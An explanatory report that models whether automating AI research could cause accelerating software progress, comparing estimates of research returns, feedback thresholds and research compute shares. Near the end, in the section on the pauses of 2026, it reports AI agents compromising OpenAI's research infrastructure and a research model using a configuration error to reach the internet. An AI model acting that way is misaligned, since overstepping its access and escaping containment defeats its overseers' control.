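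The ranges are not strictly comparable. Those for chess and Tadepalli's estimate are 95% intervals, Davidson and Forethought chose theirs by judgement, and the rest are 90% intervals.

Many of the central values are close to 1.2, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because several estimates share the same data. Davidson and Forethought both start from image recognition, and *GATE* bases its 1.25 on *Estimating Idea Production*. The spread also has large consequences. If cumulative research input grows 42.5% a year, Forethought's range for r implies yearly software progress of between 1.2× and 4.6×.

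### How Forethought arrives at 1.2

Forethought's step-by-step explanation of its figure shows how much the figure depends on judgement. Forethought starts with Epoch AI's finding that training efficiency in computer vision doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of the number of researchers. It then adjusts that number for five differences between that history and a future in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips.

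| Adjustment | r after it |
|---|---|
| Starting value from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| No new, larger scale of hardware to exploit (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by about 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The first adjustment depends on what counts as a doubling of software. Forethought counts any improvement as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of an AI system. A more efficient training method can produce a smarter model, and small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency helps as much as about 1.7 doublings of the number of copies. Studies of human productivity suggest 2.5, and Forethought settles on 2. The 9/16 is the ratio of two estimates of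 how long efficiency in image recognition takes to double. Epoch AI found 9 months, while OpenAI found 16 months at a fixed level of performance.

The final value is close to the starting one only because the large corrections nearly cancel. The upward steps multiply r by 2.9, and the downward steps then remove 70% of the result. A moderate change to any one correction could move r across 1. Forethought's separate estimate for gains in running efficiency alone is between 1 and 2. That estimate avoids the conversion from smarter models to more copies, but it still includes a guess about post-training.

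The starting point is also open to dispute. Forethought calls the computer vision data the best available, while *Estimating Idea Production* describes chess as the field with the best data. Applying the same adjustments to the chess estimate of 0.83 gives an r of about 0.7. The hardware correction comes from image recognition and may not suit chess, but the calculation shows that the result is sensitive to the choice of field.

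### Problems with measuring labour and compute

Counting authors is a crude way to measure research labour because fields borrow from one another. Transformers, for instance, rely on residual connections, a design that came from image recognition, so some of the research behind language models appears in another field's author count. Chan and colleagues point out that a narrow definition of a field leaves out such work, while a broad one includes people who contributed nothing.

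Leaving people out of the count doesn't distort the estimate as long as their number grows at the same rate as the number counted. Suppose software improves 36% a year and the number of authors in a field grows 30% a year, which gives an r of 1.2. If the total number of contributors grew only 20% a year, the true r is 1.8. Counts of company staff have a similar weakness, because they exclude academics whose published ideas the companies use.

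A bigger problem is that compute grew alongside the research workforce. Each year researchers had more chips for testing ideas, and some of the improvements they found worked only because training runs had become larger. An estimate that compares software with labour alone attributes all the resulting progress to labour. Chan and colleagues conclude that this pushes r upwards, and that r would be lower if compute stopped growing or grew slowly.

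Another Cobb-Douglas calculation shows how large the error could be. This one gives researchers and experiment compute an exponent of one half each, as Forethought assumes. In it, software grows at a continuous yearly rate of 0.99, researchers at 0.86 and compute at 1.19, which matches the 3.3-fold yearly growth in the stock of AI chips.

- Dividing software growth by labour growth gives 0.99 ÷ 0.86, or 1.15.
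- Total research input grows at the average of 0.86 and 1.19, about 1.03, so r for all inputs together is 0.97.
- If only labour can grow, half of that remains, so r for labour alone is 0.48.

The same history therefore supports an r above or below 1, depending on which inputs r covers. Cunningham and colleagues define r for all inputs together. They put both software progress and research input at roughly 3× a year, which gives an r of about 1. Chan and colleagues define r for labour alone, because they want to know what happens when AI researchers multiply while compute stays fixed. The two figures are therefore not directly comparable.

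The adjustment for labour alone may be smaller than this calculation suggests. Forethought lowers r by only a quarter to account for experiment compute no longer growing. It argues that the most informative experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, which grew along with experiment compute, so companies could never run many more of these experiments. It also thinks experiments limit post-training less. But if a Cobb-Douglas function describes research well, a quarter is too small a reduction.

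Some errors bias estimates of r in the opposite direction. Most estimates ignore post-training and better tools for using models. Counting researchers also misses the value of ability. Chan and colleagues note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one exceptional one. If AI systems become better researchers as well as more numerous, research labour could grow faster than the estimates assume.

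The equation may not hold for the sudden, very large increases in research labour that automation could bring. Economists have tested it on growth of a few percent a year, and it has no limit on how much work can happen at once, so infinite labour would produce infinite progress in a finite time. The separate values of λ and β are another reason for caution. Averaged over the three subfields, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With λ at 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if extra people never duplicated anyone's work. Forethought's λ of 0.6 implies a factor of 1.5. The two sources have similar values of r, but their estimates imply very different effects if millions of AI researchers arrive suddenly.

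### How far software can still improve

However high r is today, it cannot stay constant forever. No algorithm could give a pocket calculator the abilities of a human expert, so there must be some best possible software for any given hardware. Once software reaches that limit, further research produces no more doublings, and r is zero. Chan and colleagues conclude that r must eventually drop below 1, but they are uncertain how much progress is possible before then.

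Forethought tries to estimate how much further software could improve once AI can do all AI research. It assumes that training such a system takes about 10^28 FLOP, and that a human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP while learning over a lifetime. Human learning would then be 10,000 times as efficient, or between 100 and 1 million times given the uncertainty in both numbers.

Forethought then considers how much better than the human brain a learning system could be.

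| Possible improvement on human learning | Factor |
|---|---|
| More data for a brain-sized network | 10 to 100,000 |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 |
| Better data | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 |
| Better coordination between systems | 3 to 10 |

The amount of data has the widest range. A brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, at one per second. Under a widely used rule, language models should be trained on about 20 pieces of data for each adjustable number in the network. If the same rule applied to the brain, a network with a better balance between size and data could reach human performance with 10,000 to 100,000 times less compute. Forethought acknowledges that the best balance for a brain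 may be completely different.

Multiplying all the factors gives a total between 10^4 and 10^14, but Forethought lowers the upper end to 10^10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning puts the limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) away. Forethought estimates that effective compute has recently grown about 10× a year, so this distance equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

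These figures are mostly guesses, and they far exceed anything in the history of AI. The efficiency of matching GPT-2 has improved 700-fold, which is slightly less than three orders of magnitude. Even the low end of Forethought's range is twice as many orders of magnitude. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Forethought's range is for gains in what a fixed amount of training compute can achieve. Gains in matching an old model with less and less compute might reach a limit much sooner.

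Forethought also has to assume how r falls as software approaches its limit. It subtracts the same amount for every doubling of software, so that r reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at r₀, it falls to 1 after a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the doublings between the starting point and the limit. For a starting value of 1.2, that fraction is a sixth. If the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, the middle of Forethought's range, r then reaches 1 after software has improved about 70-fold. For a starting value of 2.4, r reaches 1 after software has improved by more than six orders of magnitude.

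The true path could differ in either direction. Returns might stay high until software is within a factor of ten of its limit, or they might collapse early because further gains require experiments too large for the available chips. Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom Forethought cites as sceptics, doubt that a software explosion could last more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress.

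## How better software feeds back into research

The examples so far have taken the growth of AI research labour as given, at 65% a year in one case. Part of that growth comes from the research itself. Because AI research labour is C = s × H × A, its growth rate is the growth of research compute (s × H) plus the growth of the software level (A). The 65% could be 40 points from added research compute and 25 from better software. If automation makes software grow faster than 25% a year, AI labour grows faster than 65%, which speeds up research again.

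### Closing the loop

Substituting s × H × A for C in Davidson's formula gives

I = L^(1−f) × (s × H × A)^f

Let g stand for a growth rate. If the automated share f stays fixed, research input grows at

g(I) = (1 − f) × g(L) + f × [g(sH) + g(A)]

Over the long run, software grows r times as fast as research input. Replacing g(I) with g(A) ÷ r leaves g(A) on both sides, and solving for it gives the steady growth rate of software:

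g(A) = r × [(1 − f) × g(L) + f × g(sH)] ÷ (1 − r × f)

The part before the division sign is the growth that added people and chips would produce by themselves. Dividing by 1 − r × f accounts for the feedback.

The table is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes an r of 1.25, with human research labour growing 20% a year and research compute growing 40%. The last column shows software growth if AI labour kept growing at 65% a year regardless of how fast software improved.

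| Automated share (f) | Growth of AI labour | Growth of software | Growth of software with AI labour at 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 85% | 45% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 140% | 100% | 53% |
| 0.7 | 380% | 340% | 64% |
| 0.8 | no steady rate | no steady rate | 70% |

The feedback adds only six percentage points to software growth when AI does a quarter of the tasks, but nearly doubles the growth rate when AI does half. These are continuous rates, so 100% means that software improves 2.7-fold each year, and 340% means 30-fold.

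The effect builds up in rounds. At an f of 0.5, added people and chips alone would make software grow 37.5% a year. This growth also increases AI labour, which does half of the research, and so adds another 23.4 percentage points. The next two rounds add 14.6 and 9.2 points, and the whole series adds up to 100% a year. The size of each round is the previous round multiplied by r × f, which is 0.625 here. At an f of 0.8, r × f is 1, so every round is as large as the last and the sum has no limit.

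Software growth takes years to approach its new steady rate, as it does after any change in research input. Suppose f jumps from 0 to 0.5 and stays there. Leaving aside the one-time gain from switching, and with no duplicated effort (λ = 1), software growth rises from 25% to 31% after one year, 60% after five and 87% after ten. Since f is unlikely to stay constant for ten years, the formula describes where growth is heading at a given level of automation.

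### When growth speeds up without more people or chips

If companies stop adding researchers and chips, a field with an r of 1.25 still needs 0.8 doublings of yearly research input after software doubles to keep growing at the same percentage rate. The better software lets the same chips run twice as much AI labour, which adds f doublings to research input. Growth slows if f is 0.5, because the field needs 0.8 doublings and gets only 0.5, and it speeds up if f is above 0.8.

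In general, growth accelerates by itself if

r × f > 1

The next table shows how long successive doublings of software take when people and chips are fixed, r stays at 1.25, λ stays at 1, and the first doubling takes a year.

| Automated share (f) | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% longer | 344 years |
| 0.5 | 23% longer | 30 years |
| 0.8 | the same | 10 years |
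| 1 | 13% shorter | 5.8 years |

Below the threshold, software keeps improving, but at a falling percentage rate. With half the tasks automated, the feedback still cuts the time needed for a thousandfold improvement from 344 years to 30.

The threshold for f is 1 ÷ r, so it depends heavily on which estimate of r is right. With Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07, AI would have to do 93% of research tasks. With Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models, it would have to do 53%. With the estimate of 0.83 from computer chess, even full automation would not be enough.

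At full automation, f is 1 and the condition becomes r > 1, which most of the literature uses. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives it by setting AI labour equal to compute times efficiency in the growth law. He calls the result strictly a "labour explosion", because the AI systems need less compute to run but become no more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

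Taken literally, the model implies that the doublings in the last row of the table shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 7.7 years. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen. He traces the absurd result to the assumption that better software feeds back instantly. In reality each trip around the loop takes some time, which he calls the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of trips fit into any period, and software improves by only a finite amount. Growth can still accelerate for a long while before the generation time reaches that minimum.

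### The condition as a product of elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general version of the same condition. They draw the feedback as arrows between quantities and give each arrow an elasticity. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. The strengths of all loops from the software level back to software progress add up, and growth accelerates by itself when the total exceeds 1.

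Their basic model has two loops. One is the direct effect of the current software level on how much progress further research makes, which has a strength of 1 − β. The other runs from better software to more capable AI to more research. In the task model with a fixed f, its strength is λ × f. The condition is therefore

(1 − β) + λ × f > 1

which is another way of writing r × f > 1, because r = λ ÷ β. With a λ of 1, a β of 0.8 and half the tasks automated, the total is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, so growth fades.

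To connect this with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into three factors whose product must exceed 1. Some of their symbols differ from those used here. Their R is research input, and their C is the capability of AI systems, not AI research labour.

| Factor | Their symbol | In the notation used here |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | ε(Ȧ,R) ÷ (1 − ε(Ȧ,A)) | r |
| Rise in research input when capability rises 1% | ε(R,C) | no equivalent |
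| Rise in capability when the software level rises 1% | ε(C,A) | no equivalent |
| Product of the last two factors | ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) | f, if the automated share is fixed |

Multiplying the last two factors removes capability from the condition. This helps because capability has no natural scale. If researchers squared the capability score, ε(C,A) would double and ε(R,C) would halve, but their product would stay the same.

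Only capabilities that help AI do AI research feed into this loop. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think software progress could accelerate while AI improves much more slowly at other work, for instance because that work requires hard-to-get data.

### How more capable AI raises the automated share

The formula above keeps f fixed. But better software also lets developers train more capable models, which take over more tasks, so f rises with the software level.

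How quickly this happens depends on how much more effective compute AI needs to go from doing 20% of cognitive tasks to doing all of them. In 2023, Davidson guessed 10^32 FLOP for 20% and 10^36 FLOP for all tasks, which is a factor of 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If f rose evenly with each doubling, each one would automate another 6% of tasks.

This makes the feedback stronger, because AI puts much more effort into a newly automated task than people did. With people and chips fixed,

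doublings of research input per doubling of software = f + rise in f × doublings of effort per task

Suppose AI puts 100 times as much effort into each of its tasks as people put into each of theirs. This 100-fold gap is 6.6 doublings, so automation contributes 0.06 × 6.6, or 0.4. With an r of 1.25, the total has to exceed 0.8. Growth therefore starts to accelerate by itself when AI does 40% of tasks, half the share needed when f is fixed. The next table repeats the calculation for other gaps.

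| Gap between 20% and 100% of tasks | Tasks automated per doubling | Contribution of automation | Share at which growth accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 12% | 0.80 | 20% or less |
| 10,000-fold | 6% | 0.40 | 40% |
| 1-million-fold | 4% | 0.27 | 53% |
| 100-million-fold | 3% | 0.20 | 60% |

This boost lasts only while there are human tasks left to automate. Once AI does every task, f stops rising and r alone determines whether growth speeds up or slows down. With the chess estimate of r = 0.83 and a 10,000-fold gap, growth would accelerate between 80% and 100% automation and then slow down. An observer could easily mistake this temporary acceleration for a lasting one.

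The size of the gap therefore matters a good deal, but the 10,000-fold figure is only a guess. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* also defines the gap over all cognitive work in the economy, and the gap for AI research may be different. Outsiders can't check the size of that gap against experience because, as Tadepalli points out, nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. The AI company Anthropic came closest by sorting its research into 378 categories and rating how far AI had automated each, but it published only the overall shares.

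The gap might also remain no matter how much effective compute grows. Ord notes that much recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. For work that can't be checked this way, even unlimited compute might not make current methods good enough. If choosing research directions is such work, f could level off well below 1.

Tadepalli instead assumes that the share of tasks only people can do shrinks by a constant percentage each time the technology improves by 1%. AI then never reaches full automation, but growth can still accelerate if the human share shrinks fast enough. To estimate how fast it shrinks, he uses the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. From the spread of task lengths in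 METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. His method uses observed data, but it assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. A short task that requires unusual judgement doesn't fit this assumption.

Raising f has limited value unless AI also becomes more efficient to run. The company in the earlier example has 1,000 researchers and AI labour worth 100,000. Its research input is 20,000 when AI does half the tasks. As f approaches 1, research input levels off at about 100,000 because the same AI labour has to cover all the work. Tadepalli compares gains in running efficiency to population growth among AI researchers. Without these gains, the research workforce stays the same size while ideas get harder to find.

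### More AI researchers or better ones

The formula for the loop contains a single software level, but software progress comes in two kinds that affect research differently. Gains in running efficiency let the same chips run more AI researchers, as in C = s × H × A. Gains in training efficiency reduce the compute needed to produce a given capability, so a developer with a fixed stock of chips can train a better model. It is much less clear how many extra AI researchers a better model is worth.

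Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider two extreme cases. If all progress is in running efficiency, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A. If all progress is in training efficiency, they assume that the effective number of researchers also rises in proportion to A, but call this assumption "potentially questionable". Both cases lead to the same condition, r > 1.

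Other sources imply different exchange rates. In estimating r, Forethought counts a doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of the number of copies, which is an exchange rate of 2. Figures from Cunningham and colleagues give a separate estimate. A 1% rise in the software level raises capability by about 6.5% on a scale based on Epoch AI's capability index, and each 1% rise in capability is equivalent to 0.15% to 0.3% more AI researchers. Multiplying these gives an exchange rate between about 1 and 2, a range that includes both the proportional assumption and Forethought's choice. The agreement is weak evidence, because the 0.15 to 0.3 comes from dividing the results of two older studies that used different tasks and models.

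The exchange rate affects the threshold as much as r does. Suppose r is 1.25, measured in training efficiency alone. If each doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of AI researchers, growth accelerates once f reaches 40%. If it is worth only half a doubling of researchers, growth never accelerates by itself, even at full automation.

There may be no constant exchange rate between the quantity and quality of researchers. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore lets quantity replace quality only within a single task. In his model, an AI system that writes better code for the same cost counts as more efficient, while one that can do a new kind of task counts as more capable. Growth accelerates only if both efficiency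 and capability improve fast enough, and under his central estimates, efficiency is the tighter constraint.

The returns to research may also differ between the two kinds of progress. Chan and colleagues warn that existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency. Even Tadepalli's newer estimate includes three measurements from training, because the data on running costs cover few models and a short period.

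Cunningham and colleagues avoid the exchange rate by modelling training and running efficiency as two separate stocks of knowledge. Progress in either one makes further progress in both easier. Their method comes from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which shows that growth becomes explosive when the combined feedback across research sectors and the wider economy overcomes diminishing returns.

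Two feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate alone can accelerate together. Suppose a 1% gain in either kind of efficiency speeds up further work on the same kind by 0.7%, which is below the threshold of 1%. If it also speeds up work on the other kind by 0.4%, the total is 1.1% and both accelerate. If the effect on the other kind is only 0.2%, the total is 0.9% and both slow down.

There is some evidence that running more AI researchers currently contributes little to research progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment by METR in which AI agents looked for ways to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars, and returns fell much faster than they do for human researchers. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are weak evidence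 of how other models would perform or how agents would do on other research tasks.

### A calculation for full automation

Chan and colleagues estimate how quickly progress would speed up if AI did all AI research. They assume that the effective number of AI researchers rises in proportion to the software level A, and they ignore limits on compute and data. The growth rate of software is then proportional to A^(λ−β).

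With Ho and Whitfill's average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, the exponent is 0.39. Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long as the last. A tenfold increase in the growth rate requires about 8.5 doublings, which Ho and Whitfill round up to nine. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, following *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

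| Doubling | Length in months | Months since the start | Software level | Speed compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 8 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 14.0 | 32 | 3.9 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 16.0 | 128 | 6.6 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 17.2 | 512 | 11.4 |

Progress is therefore ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

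The result depends on λ and β separately, not just on their ratio. If r stays the same but λ is 0.6, the value Forethought uses, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, and reaching tenfold speed takes 20 doublings and 37 months. Software would have to improve a millionfold in that time, which is the low end of Forethought's range for how much improvement is possible. The same r could therefore lead to a tenfold acceleration in a year and a half, or software may reach its limits before the acceleration gets that far.

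The 17 months also depend on the starting pace, and become 32 if the first doubling takes 8.4 months, as in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. There is no lasting acceleration if r is below 1, which the 90% intervals allow for two of Ho and Whitfill's three subfields.

The calculation also starts from today's pace, so it leaves out the growth in the workforce that full automation would itself bring. Chan and colleagues separately estimate the size of that workforce. OpenAI's compute for running models can generate about 10^13 tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as one researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a factor of ten in either direction, the range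 is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers that leading AI companies employ.

A thousandfold larger workforce would greatly speed up initial progress, but the growth law gives no credible figure for how much. It implies progress about 16,000 times as fast if λ is 1.40, and about 63 times as fast if λ is 0.6.

Chan and colleagues expect that, after the initial jump, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Chan and colleagues base their estimate on the price of running models, which falls 9- to 900-fold a year depending on the task, partly because hardware gets cheaper. At the threefold yearly gain in running efficiency reported in *The Price of Progress*, a hundredfold increase would take just over four years.

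The range of 2 million to 200 million also assumes that expert-level AI researchers need about as much compute to run as today's models. Reaching that level may take larger models, or more tokens for a day's work. The estimate also includes all the compute OpenAI uses to run models, much of which now serves customers. If a tenth of that compute went to research, the workforce would be 200,000 to 20 million.

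## When less compute goes to research

The examples so far assume that companies use a constant share of their chips to run AI researchers. They can change that share whenever another use of the chips becomes more profitable or more urgent. A changing share adds its own term to the growth of AI research labour (C):

growth of C = growth of s + growth of H + growth of A

A research compute share (s) that falls at a continuous rate of 40% a year therefore lowers the growth rate of AI research labour by 40 percentage points. A share of 10% drops to 6.7% after one year and 1.4% after five. If physical compute (H) grows at the same rate, the compute that runs AI researchers stays constant even though the company has more chips.

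In the earlier example, r is 1.25, human research labour grows 20% a year and compute grows 40%. With half of the tasks automated and a constant share, the closed-loop formula gives software growth of 100% a year. If the share falls 40% a year, it gives

1.25 × [0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × (40% − 40%)] ÷ (1 − 1.25 × 0.5) = 33%

Software growth falls by 67 percentage points rather than 40 because slower software progress further slows the growth of AI labour. AI labour growth drops from 140% to 33%.

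| Yearly change in research share | Software growth at f = 0.25 | At f = 0.5 | At f = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 100% | 340% |
| −20% | 36% | 67% | 200% |
| −40% | 27% | 33% | 60% |
| −45% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| −60% | 18% | falls towards 0 | falls towards 0 |

A fall in the share of compute going to research reduces software growth more when AI does more of the research. If the share falls 40% a year, software growth is 18 points lower at 25% automation and 280 points lower at 70%.

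### The break-even

Every entry in the −45% row is 25%, which is also how fast software grows with no automation at all. Automation shifts weight from human labour, which grows 20% a year, to AI labour. That raises the steady growth of software only if AI labour would grow faster than human labour with software still improving at its old rate of 25%:

growth of s + 40% + 25% > 20%

The condition fails once the share of compute going to research falls faster than 45% a year. Beyond that point, more automation lowers the steady growth rate. The company still gets a one-time gain from automating each task, but its AI labour keeps shrinking relative to its human staff, so it would eventually do better to give some tasks back to people.

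In general, the condition is

growth of s + growth of H > (1 − r) × growth of L

Automation can raise growth even while research compute slowly shrinks if r is above 1, but research compute has to grow if r is below 1. At recent growth rates, leading companies have a wide margin. With staff growing at a continuous rate of 86% a year and chips at 119%, the share of compute going to research would have to fall at a continuous rate of more than 140% a year to cancel the benefit of automation, a loss of about three quarters of its value every year. With the chess estimate of 0.83 for r, the limit is 104%, or a loss of about two thirds.

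A single cut in the share has a different effect from a continuing fall. Suppose the company in the example has automated half its tasks and halves the share once. With no duplicated effort (λ = 1), software growth drops at once from 100% to 71%, then climbs back to 100% over several years. Software ends up permanently about 14 months behind its old path.

### How companies divide their compute

No company publishes s. The available figures mostly cover research and development (R&D) as a whole, which also includes experiments and training runs. In the best-known estimate, Epoch AI puts OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 at about $5 billion and the cost of running models for users at $1.8 billion, so R&D took about three quarters of the total. About $500 million of the R&D compute went to the final training runs of released models, and most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic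 research and unreleased models. The spending totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter.

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed on the stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) used those disclosures to find that final runs took 22.6% of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much as either company, so final runs seem to take a minority of spending regardless of a company's size. These figures measure dollars, however, and chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so experiments account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

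More recent figures show the R&D share of compute moving in opposite directions at two companies. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* projects that OpenAI's R&D compute spending would grow to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies a 2025 total of about $17 billion. On these figures, R&D would have fallen from three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending to just over half, a continuous decline of about 31%. The comparison is rough because the R&D projection and the total come from different estimates. R&D spending still grew 1.8-fold, because the total grew faster than the share fell.

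Training, research and internal use took at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, up from about 52% a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Total compute spending grew 3.8-fold, while spending on these uses grew 4.9-fold. Internal use includes work outside research, so these numbers slightly overstate the R&D share.

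Within R&D compute, the part that runs AI researchers has grown much faster. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported that the share of research compute spent on running models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI cautions that such adoption figures don't measure research progress on their own. The share can't keep growing this fast for long. It must have started at 1% or less to grow 100-fold, and if it is now 10%, it can grow only another tenfold.

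OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an idea of how large s is now. By mid-August, the median coding-agent user in OpenAI's research organisation used more than $600 of model output a day at customer prices, and those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. For every thousand users, that is about $0.2 billion a year at the median rate and $2.6 billion at the 90th-percentile rate, or 0.4% to 5% of a $50 billion compute budget. The true cost is probably lower, because customer prices include a profit margin. If s is only a few percent, it can keep rising for some time even while R&D as a whole loses compute to customers. To offset the fall at OpenAI in 2025, the part of R&D compute that runs AI researchers would have needed to grow by only 37%.

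### What takes compute away from research

Serving customers is the most obvious competing use for research chips. Anthropic says in its filing that demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, and OpenAI says demand is growing faster than capacity. When chips are this scarce, each one that runs an AI researcher could have served paying customers instead. Anthropic earned about $6.80 in revenue for every dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026, compared with $1.14 a year earlier. These are averages, and the next dollar spent may bring in less, but the incentive to move chips from research to customers has clearly grown.

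Anthropic also has a strong reason not to give research less compute. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as making AI that improves AI the core of the business plan. He also reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals without such AI.

Larger final training runs can also take compute from AI researchers, but these runs start with a small share of R&D compute. If their share grew from 10% to 30%, the share left for other R&D would fall from 90% to 70%, a one-time loss of 22%. The more capable model produced by a larger run would offset part of this loss because it could take over more tasks.

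A shortage of chips has the same effect as a smaller share, because s and H enter the sum in the same way. If the company in the example kept its share constant but couldn't add any chips, software growth would again drop from 100% to 33%. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that renting a computer that matches a human brain's rate of calculation would cost about $10 an hour, but warns that this price might not last once AI adds trillions of dollars to the economy, because everyone would then want the same chips.

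One company's compute can grow faster than the world's chip supply for a while if the company takes chips from other users. The leading AI companies have room to do this because they don't use most of the world's AI compute (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*). Once they run out of chips to take, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply. Companies already spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, and Epoch AI thinks a faster build-out would require dramatic changes in the economy. If this spending tripled every year, it would reach nearly $27 trillion a year after three years, close to the annual output of the United States.

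Power and local politics also limit data centre growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years total $85 billion. In June, the federal energy regulator ordered the six regional grid operators it oversees to justify or reform their rules for connecting large electricity users, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

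### The pauses of 2026

A company can also deliberately stop using some of its chips for research. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that it used for training. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in August, according to a statement quoted by Constellation Research. In its September post, OpenAI reported that some work had resumed under stronger controls while other work remained paused.

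OpenAI's data show how easily compute moves from one model to others. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most advanced model, because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the loss. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the data, and that the total fell by only about 2%. However, the data cover only reinforcement learning, and an experiment on an older model may teach researchers less than one on Astra.

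A second pause affected AI research labour more directly. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1. OpenAI's statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, says that the company resumed both reinforcement learning and "internal inference of our frontier models" that day. Internal inference means running models for the company's own work, including its research. So for 11 days OpenAI could not use its most capable models for research, and any AI help had to come from weaker ones.

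Pauses this short have little effect in the growth model. In the example with half the tasks automated, stopping all software research for two weeks while the company keeps hiring and adding chips leaves software 3.8% behind its old path. Half of that gap closes within 2.3 years, because the easier discoveries have yet to be made and the company now has more people and chips to make them. Above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, the percentage gap would widen.

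A company that pauses alone also risks losing ground to competitors. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that laboratories and countries should start building tools to coordinate such pauses. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic won't slow down alone and says pacing has to apply across the industry.

### How revenue pays for more compute

Serving customers takes chips away from research today, but the revenue can pay for more chips later. The growth of AI research labour depends on the sum of the growth rates of research's share of compute, s, and physical compute, H. If s falls 40% a year, this growth does not slow as long as the extra revenue raises the growth of H by at least 40 percentage points.

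Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to their condition for acceleration, which is that the strengths of three loops must add up to more than 1. In their notation, C is again the capability of AI systems, and Y is either the revenue of one AI company or the output of the whole economy. T is training compute, D is data, E is experiment compute, and K is the compute that runs AI researchers.

| Loop | Strength |
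|---|---|
| Better software makes AI more capable, which speeds up research | ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) ÷ [1 − ε(Ȧ,A)] |
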